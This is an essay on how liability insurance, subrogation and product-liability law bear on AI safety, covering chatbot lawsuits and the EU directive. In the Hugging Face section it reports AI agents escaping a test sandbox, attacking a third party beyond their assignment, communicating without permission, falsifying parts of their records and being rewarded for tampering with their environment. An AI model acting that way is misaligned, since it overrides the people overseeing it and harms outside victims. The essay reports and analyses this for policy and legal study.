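# Liability Insurance, Subrogation and the Safety of AI Deployment

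## How liability insurance can raise or lower safety

Liability insurance pays what a person or business legally owes to people it has harmed. Doctors, drivers, manufacturers and airlines carry it, often because a law or a customer insists. Because insurers pay for their customers' accidents, they want fewer of them, and in several industries they have inspected premises, written safety rules and charged careful customers less. Lawyers, economists and a few startups now ask whether insurers could do the same for artificial intelligence, both for developers, which train AI models and supply them to others, and for deployers, which use a model in their own products or operations. The answer is not obvious, because a company whose insurer will pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it.

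### What a policy does

The buyer of a liability policy pays a premium, usually once a year. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a developer holds a policy with a $1m deductible and a $10m limit, and a court orders it to pay $4m to people whom its model harmed. The developer pays $1m and the insurer pays $3m. If the court had awarded $15m, the insurer would have paid $10m and the developer the other $5m. Liability insurers usually also pay for the policyholder's legal defence, which gives them a say in how the policyholder responds to a claim.

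First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses. If an AI agent wipes a retailer's stock records, the retailer needs first-party cover, since it isn't liable to anyone else for the loss. If the same agent gives a customer dangerous advice and the customer sues, the retailer needs liability cover.

After paying a claim, an insurer can often seek to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. This right is called subrogation, and the insurer exercises it in the policyholder's place. When a faulty heater burns down a warehouse, the warehouse's insurer pays the owner and may then sue the heater's manufacturer. Likewise, a deployer's insurer could pay for a harm and then try to recover the money from the model's developer, as far as the law and the deployer's contract with the developer allow. The developer would then have a reason to take care even if it had no insurance itself.

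People buy insurance to move money from times when they need it little to times when they need it badly (Baker and Siegelman, 2013, *Behavioral Economics and Insurance Law*). Insurers face two problems because they cannot see everything about their customers' risks and behavior. Riskier customers are keener to buy insurance (adverse selection), and customers who have bought it may take less care than before (moral hazard). Insurers respond by screening applicants, excluding losses that a policyholder causes deliberately or recklessly, and using deductibles so that the policyholder bears part of the loss.

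### One safety measure, four developers

The effect of liability insurance on safety depends heavily on the details, as an example shows. Suppose a developer can spend $1m a year on a safety measure, such as longer testing before each release, that cuts the yearly chance of a certain accident from 5% to 2%. The accident would do $100m of harm to other people, so the measure reduces expected harm from $5m a year to $2m. Spending $1m to avoid $3m of harm is worthwhile for society. Suppose also that the law makes the developer liable for the full amount of harm, and that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

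An uninsured developer able to pay $100m buys the measure. Its expected liability falls by $3m, and it comes out $2m ahead.

Now suppose that developer has full insurance at a flat premium of $5m. The premium is the same with or without the extra testing, so the developer would spend $1m and save nothing. This moral hazard leads it to skip the testing, and expected harm stays at $5m.

If the insurer can see whether the developer does the testing, it charges $5m without the testing and $2m with it. The developer then pays for the testing, because spending $1m on it saves $3m in premiums.

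The last developer has no insurance and only $20m of assets, so it could pay at most $20m of a $100m award, and its victims would bear the other $80m. Spending $1m on safety would reduce its expected payment from $1m (5% of $20m) to $0.4m (2% of $20m). It will not spend $1m to save $0.6m. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it might owe. The threat of a lawsuit deters such a company too little.

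The same formula applies to all four. The measure lowers the chance of the accident by three percentage points, so a developer buys it only if 3% of the amount it has at stake exceeds $1m, which requires a stake above about $33m. Under a flat premium with a $10m deductible, the measure would save the developer only $0.3m, and the deductible would have to exceed $33m to be enough on its own. A premium discount has to exceed $1m, so an insurer that only half trusts the testing can still offer enough, but a token discount would have no effect. Costlier precautions are harder to induce. A measure that had the same effect for $2.5m would still be worth having, but only a developer with more than $83m at stake would pay for it.

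If a developer can pay for the harm it causes and weighs the risk correctly, insurance can at best leave safety unchanged. With a premium that depends on its care, the developer does the same as it would uninsured. With a flat premium it takes less care, and expected harm rises from $2m a year back to $5m. Insurance can improve safety when the developer has only $20m. Full cover at a premium that depends on care would raise its stake from $20m to $100m, and it would buy the safety measure. Insurance therefore improves on liability alone only where something already weakens care and the insurer can observe care well enough to reward it.

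The $20m developer has no reason to buy insurance voluntarily. It expects to pay $1m a year without insurance, but with insurance it would pay either a $5m premium or a $2m premium plus $1m for the testing. Someone, such as a legislature or a customer with bargaining power, has to require it to buy insurance.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) builds a general framework on this logic and applies it to the companies that train the most advanced AI models. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup with a commercial interest in the answer, but states that the company did not fund the paper. He reports strong evidence from environmental law that companies with few assets take less care, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

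He also describes two complications from the economics literature. The economist Randolph Beard pointed out that a company near its limit spends partly other people's money on safety, since in a bankruptcy that money would have gone to the victims anyway, and this lowers the company's own cost of precaution. But the $20m developer, having bought the testing, goes bankrupt in only 2% of years, so the subsidy is worth 2% of $1m, or $20,000, which is far too little to change its decision. The law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell observed that the effect shrinks as accidents get rarer, so it offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

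The other, more important complication is that a company's owners stand to lose future profits, as well as present assets, if the company fails. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modelled this. Suppose the $20m developer's owners expect future profits worth another $15m. Their stake becomes $35m, so they buy the safety measure after all. A young company with high expected profits may thus be more careful than its balance sheet suggests. But in the same model, owners who mainly fear running out of money or losing to a rival take even less care than the simple calculation predicts, because each dollar spent on safety brings that failure closer. Trout thinks most AI startups are in this position.

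### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue (2012) make an optimistic case that private insurers can, and already do, take over part of the work of setting safety standards and checking that people meet them. They reason that insurers hold large records of accidents and, once they have collected a premium, save money on every loss that does not happen. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and win customers from rivals.

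The condensed version of the argument, published by the Cato Institute, adds that a policyholder knows which precautions it takes but may have little idea what each is worth, a point the standard account of moral hazard leaves out. Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warning labels, and pollution insurers send engineers to look at how a landfill is built. An insurer can also offer a discount for a precaution and let each policyholder judge whether the discount justifies the expense, whereas a government agency has to decide whether to require the precaution of everyone.

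In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff sort what liability insurers do into seven activities: risk-based pricing, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), contract design, claims management, loss prevention services, research and education, and dealings with public regulators. There is agreement that insurers do these things, but not on whether the result is fewer accidents than there would be with no insurance at all.

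Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, answered in 2022 that they mostly do not. Their central objection is that insurance creates moral hazard, and most of the insurer's devices only remove some of it. In the worked example, an insurer that replaces a flat premium with one that follows care only returns the solvent developer to the level of care it took without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz regard that as damage control, and the arithmetic supports their view for solvent, clear-sighted companies. It does not settle the matter for companies like the $20m developer, whose care was poor before they had insurance.

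They also raise a practical objection, which Trout accepts. When an insurer spends money on making its policyholders safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer those customers a lower premium. Insurers who foresee this will spend less on prevention than the accidents would justify, and the more fiercely they compete, the less they will spend. Competition therefore both supports and weakens Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument, because it rewards an insurer for finding a cheap precaution but also lets rivals capture that reward.

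Insurers can also lower safety when a policyholder's liability doesn't match the harm it does. A liability insurer loses money when its policyholder has to pay, which doesn't happen every time somebody is hurt. If lawyers can defeat claims for less money than engineers can prevent accidents, the insurer will hire lawyers. Trout calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and cites research on cyber insurance in which lawyers hired by insurers helped keep damaging findings hidden. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) suggests that insurers may even gain from greater risk, because the ransoms they pay finance more hacking, which increases demand for insurance. Each insurer still wants its own customers to have fewer losses this year, so the worry applies mainly where insurers can act together, for instance in lobbying. Even Abraham and Schwarcz, who are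 sceptics, doubt that insurers do this on purpose.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites one study of American car insurance that found strong signs of moral hazard, but also a wider literature comparing compensation schemes across states that found no conclusive rise in accidents. Insurers who cover company directors often fail to take steps that would restrain misconduct. The Cato Institute article, however, cites some direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers tied an employer's premium to its own injury record, especially at larger firms.

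The best available evidence on when liability insurance raises or lowers safety comes from studies of pollution. According to Trout, insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes increased harm and at best reduced it a little, while insurance for rare, severe events such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. These findings come from separate studies of different insurance schemes, so the cases may have differed in more than the size of the accidents. Still, Trout's framework predicts this pattern.

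### When the benefit exceeds the moral hazard

The first step in the framework is to identify what was already weakening care before insurance. The second is to assess whether insurers are in a position to strengthen care by more than their own cover weakens it. Trout calls the difference between that strengthening and weakening the net regulatory effect.

The textbook answer to the opening question is a company's lack of assets. Trout expected to find this problem at the big AI developers but did not. He tested whether companies could pay a liability of about $20bn, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while several startups probably could not. He used company accounts from 2025 that have aged quickly, so his sorting of individual startups is of little use now, but his reasoning holds up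 better. If a developer can pay $20bn unaided, adding $20bn of insurance does little to improve its incentives, and in a catastrophe many times larger, the insurers would run out of money too.

He places more weight on other pressures. Developers are racing for a market that their leaders describe as decisive, and preventing a rare disaster wins few customers. Safety research costs a lot up front, and competitors can copy the results. One company's disaster would damage every developer's reputation, so each is tempted to rely on the others' caution. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and governments may rescue an industry they consider vital. His evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risk is suggestive at best. It consists of press reports of hurried safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority.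 Neither measures how much care a developer takes or how much would be enough.

A premium that only matches expected losses would not slow the race, because it gives a developer the same trade-off as full liability, as the worked example showed. Trout therefore hopes that insurers will do more than set prices. They might refuse cover below some minimum standard, pay for safety research, and study rare disasters that a founder would rather not think about. An insurer has no stake in which of its policyholders wins the race. Trout expects insurers at most to hold everyone in the race to a minimum level of precaution, well below the ideal level of care.

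Trout expects insurance to do more about harm to third parties than about harm to customers, because customers can leave. A developer whose model invents facts loses sales, particularly to banks and hospitals, and whoever fixes the problem gains them. That pressure exists even without liability or insurance, so an insurer has less to correct. Third parties can't take their business elsewhere because they never bought anything. Trout's example is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Apart from government regulation, liability is the main thing that makes the developer count the victims' losses, so if something weakens liability, the market largely fails to correct for it.

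The distinction is not exact, because customers can only punish dangers they notice, and a business that builds an AI system deep into its operations may be unable to tell how safe it is. An insurer that tests the system and stakes its own money on the result gives that business credible evidence. Ben-Shahar and Logue consider product safety a natural field for liability insurers, but their comparison is with health and life insurers, who rarely ask what products their policyholders use. Liability insurers can do much more for product safety than health and life insurers do and still add little to what the market already does.

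Whether insurers raise safety in practice depends on the type of insurer and what it covers. Insurers put more work into a few large policies than into many small ones; people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100m get disproportionate attention. When a risk is new, an insurer can sell small policies cheaply and learn from the claims. But a catastrophic claim could bankrupt it, so it must study catastrophic risks beforehand or decline to cover them. In Trout's account, specialist insurers do better than generalists, and mutual insurers do best because their policyholders own them and so gain directly from each other's care.

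The effect of insurance on safety depends just as much on the law. Under a negligence rule, a company owes damages only if it took less care than it should have, and courts often judge that by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer covering the whole industry would then want every policyholder to meet the usual standard, but it might resist research that raised the standard and exposed them all to new claims. Strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless, removes that incentive and leaves less to dispute in court. Trout concludes that insurers could do the most good with large policies for catastrophic harm to third parties, and that the market will not supply these on its own. He works for an AI insurance startup, and insurers stand to gain from compulsory insurance. It counts somewhat in his favour that he sees much less reason for governments to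 intervene over smaller harms to customers, which his employer and other such startups had begun to cover.

Insurance changes what a developer does only if several conditions hold, and the failure of one can undo the rest. A court must be able to hold the developer or deployer liable, and someone must be able to prove what caused the harm. The policy must cover the loss. Insurers need to know which safety conditions to set, check that policyholders meet them, and lower the premium when care improves. If the deployer holds the policy, its insurer must recover the cost from the developer through subrogation. All of this depends on loss data, the records of past claims and incidents from which insurers learn what goes wrong and what it costs. Insurers must also be able to survive a single failure that affects many policyholders at once. Finally, a government may have to require insurance, because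 the companies that most need it may be the least willing to buy it.

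## Establishing who is liable for harm by an AI system and proving the cause

A liability insurer pays only when its policyholder owes somebody money, so its premium depends on how often victims can win a claim as well as how often accidents happen. In the worked example, the well-funded developer expected to pay $5m a year without the extra testing, assuming its victims could always prove their case. If they could prove the cause of only one accident in five, it would expect to pay $1m for the same number of accidents. The testing would then save only $0.6m in damages, so neither the developer nor its insurer would spend $1m on it.

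Liability insurance can pay victims when a developer lacks the money to do so, but it doesn't help victims who can't prove their claims. If an insurer expects victims to win one case in five, it will set premiums to cover only those wins, even if the law requires developers to buy the policy. A deployer's first-party insurer can cover the deployer's own losses without establishing fault, but it still needs proof to recover any of that money from the developer.

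### Negligence and strict product liability

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused a kind of harm for which courts award damages. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the worked example, a developer that refused to spend $1m to avoid $3m of harm would fail that test. Claimants seldom have such exact figures, so they need the developer's test results and internal warnings, and an expert who can tell the court what a careful developer would have done.

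Software poses no special obstacle to a negligence claim, because negligence concerns the developer's conduct rather than what it sold. A claim can be based on a careless release, a slow response to a warning, or an experiment that never left the company's own computers. The main gap is purely financial loss. Courts are reluctant to make a careless company pay for a stranger's lost income when the stranger has suffered no injury or property damage, and many AI failures cause only financial loss.

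Under strict product liability, the claimant must show that the product was defective when it left the defendant's hands and that the defect injured them, but doesn't have to show carelessness. American courts distinguish between manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. Every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), so it is hard to describe a harmful answer as a manufacturing defect, and most claims against AI developers attack the design or the warnings. To prove a design defect, claimants in many states must point to a reasonable alternative design. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, a claimant can instead show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

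American courts have long been unsure whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill from mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the publisher because the ideas in a book are not a product, but it said that software that fails to work might be one. A chatbot is hard to classify under this distinction because it is software whose function is to produce text.

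### The lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia's lawsuit produced the first important ruling on the point. Her son Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after long exchanges with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. She sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She also allowed Garcia to pursue Google as a component maker.

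In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also settled with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court documents did not disclose the terms of any of the settlements, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). Judge Conway's ruling is so far only one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts do not have to follow. The settlements are even less useful to an insurer, because they don't show what a jury would have decided or what such a claim costs.

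The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, so the case could test both strict liability and negligence on the same facts. OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and blamed misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms.

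National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered joint handling of twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the eight cases in the claimants' motion relied on negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety statute as carelessness in itself. Under that theory, a claimant does not have to argue over what a reasonable developer would do, but it applies only where a statute already forbids the conduct.

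A year after the Raines filed their suit, the court was still organising the litigation. In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In a separate federal case, over a man who killed his mother and himself, a judge refused in April to pause the case to wait for the state courts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the ruling depended on how far the cases overlap, so it did not settle whether OpenAI is liable.

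### California's suit and the other state cases

State governments have also sued, and their claims differ from the families'. Florida's attorney general pleaded negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other counts, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to the states' earlier claims against Meta.

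California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Attorney General Rob Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

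*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta describing the company's duty in terms that would suit a negligence claim: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". But liability insurers don't pay for most of the remedies the state wants, which are court orders, the surrender of profits, restitution, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though counting every misled customer would make it far larger. Either way, California's insurance code forbids insurers to pay penalties or restitution that the attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law. The suit may well change how OpenAI tests its models, but mainly through the court's orders and what OpenAI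 has to pay from its own funds.

### The European directive

The European Union has settled by legislation some points that American courts are still working out. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, whether it runs on the user's device or on the supplier's servers, and makes the developer of an AI system liable as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, but the claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive makes each of these easier to prove.

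European disclosure rules let a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible ask the court to order the developer to hand over relevant material. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Such access is a bigger change in Europe, where many national courts have offered much less, than it would be in the United States, where claimants already get broad access to a defendant's documents before trial.

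The directive also lets claimants rely on presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective if any of these holds:

- the developer failed to disclose the evidence that the court ordered it to disclose;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically produces. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

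The last rule could matter most for AI, but nobody knows yet how easily courts will find proof "excessively difficult" or a defect "likely". National judges will probably disagree until the EU's Court of Justice decides. Developers can also still escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, unless a member state has removed that defence. They will be tempted to use it whenever a model behaves in a way they did not expect. Each published incident weakens the defence, because other developers can hardly claim that the same behaviour was undiscoverable.

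The directive leaves out many of the losses that deployers worry about. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. A company whose AI agent ruins its accounts has to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

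### Reconstructing a failure

Presumptions determine who loses when the cause is unclear, but an insurer needs an investigation to learn what went wrong and what to prevent next time. Fire insurers have relied on investigators for generations. Under the standard American guide, from the National Fire Protection Association, investigators should find where a fire started before they ask why. They study burn patterns, interview witnesses and examine damage to the electrical wiring. Once they have narrowed down the place, they look there for a source of heat, the first material that caught fire and the event that brought the two together. They test each explanation against the evidence. If none has positive support, they should report the cause as undetermined, even when they have ruled out all but one of the explanations they considered.

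The method is less reliable than its long history suggests. In 2005, US federal investigators set fire to two rooms near Las Vegas and asked 53 fire investigators to name the quarter of each room in which the fire began. Three answered correctly for each room, whereas random guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers. The rooms had burned for only a couple of minutes after everything in them was alight, but that was long enough to destroy or disguise the patterns.

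Someone investigating an AI failure can first find the origin, which is the earliest step at which the system departed from what its operator intended, and then look for the cause. A good log shows the origin because it contains the prompts, the documents the model read, its answers and its tool calls (the commands through which it operates other software). The cause might lie in the model's training, the deployer's instructions, access that the system didn't need, text that an outsider planted, or a monitor that nobody switched on.

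Unlike a fire investigator, the AI investigator can often run the event again. Suppose an accountancy firm's agent deletes a client's books. The investigator restores the same model, prompt and files, runs the task 1,000 times and sees 40 deletions. With a step that asks a person to confirm each deletion, there are 10. With a clearer prompt but no confirmation step, there are 30. The share of failures that a precaution would have prevented is

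(failure rate without it − failure rate with it) ÷ failure rate without it.

The estimated probability that the confirmation step would have prevented the loss is (40 − 10) ÷ 40, or 75%. For the clearer prompt it is 25%. Civil courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not, so the missing confirmation step counts as a cause of the loss and the vague prompt does not. These figures hold only if the precaution creates no new failures and the reruns resemble the original event closely enough.

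Investigators often can't recreate the conditions that led an AI system to cause harm. Models choose their words partly at random, websites change, and a message from another agent may have affected the outcome. The developer may be the only party with the model version and settings, while the deployer has the prompts and tool logs. The model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to the cause either, because it may omit what influenced the output. Someone investigating an AI incident can therefore have far better evidence than a fire investigator, or almost none, depending on what each company chose to record before the incident.

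*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This is sensible because the insurer has leverage over its policyholder then, though it has much less over a developer it doesn't insure.

### What the Hugging Face investigation established

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets and some internal data.

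OpenAI published its findings in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. Few AI failures will get this much scrutiny. METR and the researcher had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and access to OpenAI's researchers.

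Investigators could say with confidence whose agents broke into Hugging Face. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never released, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. METR also established that the agents had been instructed to use only one specified weakness for each task, and that many recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their assignment. So the agents were not doing what their operator had asked when they broke in.

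There is also good evidence that OpenAI had notice of the danger. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but says the people who led its response in early July did not understand what the earlier signs meant. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A court would have to decide what a reasonable company would have understood in June, without knowing what would happen in July.

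It is harder to say whether more care would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had run the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. The question was outside METR's remit, but METR thought one set of filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. Both statements would help a claimant because they point to a precaution that already existed. But detecting an attack doesn't by itself stop it, and people let the test continue after the June alarm detected something. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week afterwards, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

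The investigations also did not rule out several competing explanations. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings, which "may have contributed" to the later behavior. But 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, so failure at impossible tasks may have mattered as much as training. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need an experiment like the one with the accountancy agent. They could retrain the model without the faulty rewards, or rerun the test without the impossible tasks, and count the break-ins. The answer hardly matters for a negligence claim against OpenAI, because OpenAI trained the model, chose the tasks and ran the test. If one company had trained the model and another had tested it, the whole dispute might depend on which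 explanation was right.

METR acknowledged limits on how far its evidence could be trusted. OpenAI set the dates it could examine and could remove non-public information from its report. The records lacked times for individual actions, which METR had to reconstruct, and the agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the records. There was so much text that METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free, and its staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. An opposing lawyer would use all of this to challenge the findings. Such an investigation is also too expensive for small claims, since no insurer will spend $400,000 to find the cause of a $50,000 loss.

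Strict product liability would be of little use to Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the models, not selling them, and the European directive excludes claims by companies. American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and the law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for extending it to the training and deployment of advanced AI. But that doctrine is meant for dangers that remain even when everyone takes reasonable care, so evidence that ordinary safeguards would have stopped the agents would strengthen a negligence claim and weaken a strict liability claim.

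### When several firms contributed

Most AI systems come from more than one company. A developer trains the model, a deployer writes the instructions, and others supply the data and tools. Courts apportion responsibility for harm among them. Suppose a jury awards a victim $10m and finds the deployer 60% responsible and the developer 40%, but the deployer can pay only $1m. If each company owes only its own share, the victim gets $5m. Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand the full amount from either company, so the developer pays $9m and is unlikely to recover the extra $5m from the deployer.

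Joint liability protects victims, and the European directive adopts it. California applies it to losses such as medical bills and lost earnings but not to pain and suffering. Under joint liability, a developer's insurer also has to worry about the finances of every deployer that uses the model, though it may never have inspected those deployers.

Neither rule provides a way to arrive at 60% and 40%. If an accident needed both a reckless model and a careless instruction, then removing either would have prevented it, and reruns would give each a score of 100%. The jury has to divide the blame by judgment, and two juries may divide it differently. Trout argues that insurance works best alongside a no-fault rule or one that makes a single party exclusively liable. That would end the arguments over shares. But an exclusive rule would give the other companies less reason to be careful, which is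 a serious drawback when the deployer decides what an agent is allowed to access.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, but others played a part. The agents exploited weaknesses in another company's software and in Hugging Face's own systems, and they used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. A court could reduce any award to Hugging Face if it found the company's security careless. If an OpenAI customer had been running the agents, its contract would probably have limited what it could recover from OpenAI.

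### When the model has changed

Raine concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. A rerun on a newer model proves little about how the old one behaved. Developers also update models without changing their names, so a deployer may not know which version it was using when an accident happened.

American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. In federal court, however, a jury may presume that lost electronic records were damaging only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. A developer that routinely deletes old logs before anyone complains therefore runs little risk. The European presumption for failure to disclose has a similar weakness, because a company can only hand over what it still has, although a claimant might then argue that proof had become excessively difficult. The directive deals well with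 updates, because a developer that still controls its model after release remains liable for defects its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

Federal courts normally don't let a claimant use safety improvements made after an incident to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies don't put off repairs for fear of lawsuits. The rule is good for safety, but it makes the original model more important as evidence. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the Hugging Face break-in, according to METR, so an investigator could in principle still test it. An insurer could require the same for any model involved in a large claim, as long as its policy said so beforehand.

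### When the harm is statistical

Sometimes records show that a system has harmed people but not which people. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's users would have had a certain kind of breakdown this year anyway, and the chatbot raises the number to 130. It caused 30 of the 130 cases, so each claimant has a 23% chance of having been harmed by it. All of them fail the more-likely-than-not test, and the developer pays nothing. Claimants can pass the test only if the chatbot more than doubles the number of cases. If the number rose to 250, each claimant would have a 60% chance and all 250 could win, so the developer would pay for 100 breakdowns it did not cause.

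Market-share liability helps plaintiffs who know what product harmed them but not which company made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy. Many companies had sold the drug using the same formula, and decades later nobody could tell whose pills a particular mother had taken. California's Supreme Court let the women recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. Chatbot users generally know which company's product they used but can't show that it harmed them, so market-share liability doesn't solve their problem.

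Market-share liability might fit a fraud or cyberattack that an unidentified model carried out. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a claimant could easily sue the companies that make up most of the market. But unlike DES pills, AI models are not all alike. Charging developers by market share would make a large, careful developer pay for accidents that its own safeguards would have prevented, and would not reward any developer for improving its safeguards.

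Proportional damages would fit the breakdown example much better. If each of the 130 claimants received 23% of their loss, the developer would pay for 30 breakdowns, the number it caused, and an insurer could price the risk from the same statistics. American courts award similar damages to patients whose doctors reduced their chance of recovery, but have seldom done so in other kinds of cases.

That leaves public claims, in which a state doesn't have to match each injury to its cause, but these have had mixed results. California courts held former lead paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance, and the companies eventually agreed to pay $305m. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465m opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law does not cover the sale of a lawful product. An insurer estimating the cost of the state suits against OpenAI would have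 to allow for either result.

### When a user or criminal intervened

An AI model often causes harm only because a person acts on its output. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI after her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Florida's complaint cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by a man accused of a mass shooting. In such cases the developer will argue that someone else's choice was the real cause.

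Courts generally ask whether that choice was foreseeable. If the risk that someone would act that way is what made the developer's conduct careless, the act doesn't excuse the developer. The developer of a chatbot that gives medical advice to patients can expect some of them to follow it. Claims over a suicide are harder to win, because courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ended the defendant's liability. They made exceptions where the defendant had brought on the person's mental state or had a duty to look after them. The families suing OpenAI will have to show that their cases fit such exceptions or persuade courts to widen them.

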